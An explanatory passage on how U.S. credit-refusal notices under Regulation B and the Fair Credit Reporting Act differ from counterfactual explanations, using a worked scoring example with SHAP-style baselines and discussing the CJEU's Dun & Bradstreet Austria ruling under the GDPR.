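In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, but not to tell them what changes would lead to approval. A lender can't only say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

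The commentary describes two acceptable ways for lenders with scoring systems to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can cover all applicants, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Choosing between these averages means choosing a baseline. When the score is a plain sum of the points, the shortfalls are the SHAP values without their minus signs.

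We can calculate both sets of shortfalls for our applicant. The past applicants at or just above the pass mark are those who scored 60 or 61.

| Factor | Points below the average for all past applicants | Points below the average for those who scored 60 or 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Debt | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Income | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Savings | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Both methods give the same order, and a notice that listed the four factors in this order would be accurate. But an applicant who took it as advice and fixed the top two would reach only 57 points, and the lender would refuse them again. Fixing two factors would be enough for only two pairs, and both include income, which is third on the list. The applicant could not learn this from the notice, or how many factors they need to improve.

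Regulation B doesn't require the reasons to be in order. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. The Act requires these factors to be in order of their effect on the score, but it doesn't specify a baseline for measuring that effect.

Suppose our lender's points were a credit score of this kind. Income would rank first and credit history second when measured against the best possible values. An applicant who fixed those two would reach 61 points and get the loan. Both orders correctly describe effects on the score, but only this one happens to start with two features that are enough to get the loan, and the applicant can't tell which kind of list they have.

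The two laws also require explanations of different things. Key factors explain a credit score, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision, which may depend on more than that score. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender that discloses the key factors must still give its reasons for the refusal.

In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex to interpret easily. The circulars are only guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

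### What both kinds of notice assume

Barocas and colleagues treat principal reasons and counterfactuals as two versions of the same practice, because both mention only a few features. They argue that both rely on assumptions the recipient can't see, including that each feature corresponds to something a person can change without affecting the others, and that the lender's data can show how hard a change is. Neither kind of notice accounts for the rest of the person's life, and both assume that the model is stable, that more of a favorable feature always helps, and that the only outcomes are yes and no.

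In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, the data doesn't show that childcare keeps a parent from working extra shifts, so the counterfactual may be to earn $10,000 more. The parent might easily use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. A list of reasons that included credit use could at least suggest this option, but it wouldn't show how much of a reduction was enough.

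A counterfactual notice depends more on the model staying the same than a list of reasons does. Suppose our applicant spends a year improving their income and debt, and meanwhile the lender raises the threshold from 60 to 61. The applicant now has 60 points and is refused again, although better income and credit history would still have been enough. The list of reasons based on all past applicants would be the same at either threshold, because it doesn't specify which improvements would be enough.

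Assuming that a lender's decision is only yes or no can also mislead applicants. An applicant who meets every target in a counterfactual may get a loan at an interest rate they can't afford, and they wouldn't learn this from a notice that covers only approval.

Telling applicants more would solve some of these problems, but lenders have reasons to resist: with enough counterfactuals, people could find superficial ways to pass or even reconstruct the model's decision rule. Because our applicant starts with the worse value of every feature, the three flip sets together reveal the lender's decision for every possible applicant. A lender that shows only one of them keeps most of the rule secret.

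### The European ruling

European law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

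Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court added that the Austrian judges could instead accept an explanation of how far a variation in the person's data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

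The ruling therefore permits a counterfactual answer but requires neither that nor a ranking. Telling our applicant that higher income and lower debt would have led to approval seems to fit the court's description well. But a lender that varied one feature at a time could also truthfully report that no change to income, debt, credit history or savings would have altered the result. An applicant who read only that might conclude that nothing could get them the loan, although two changes together would have been enough.
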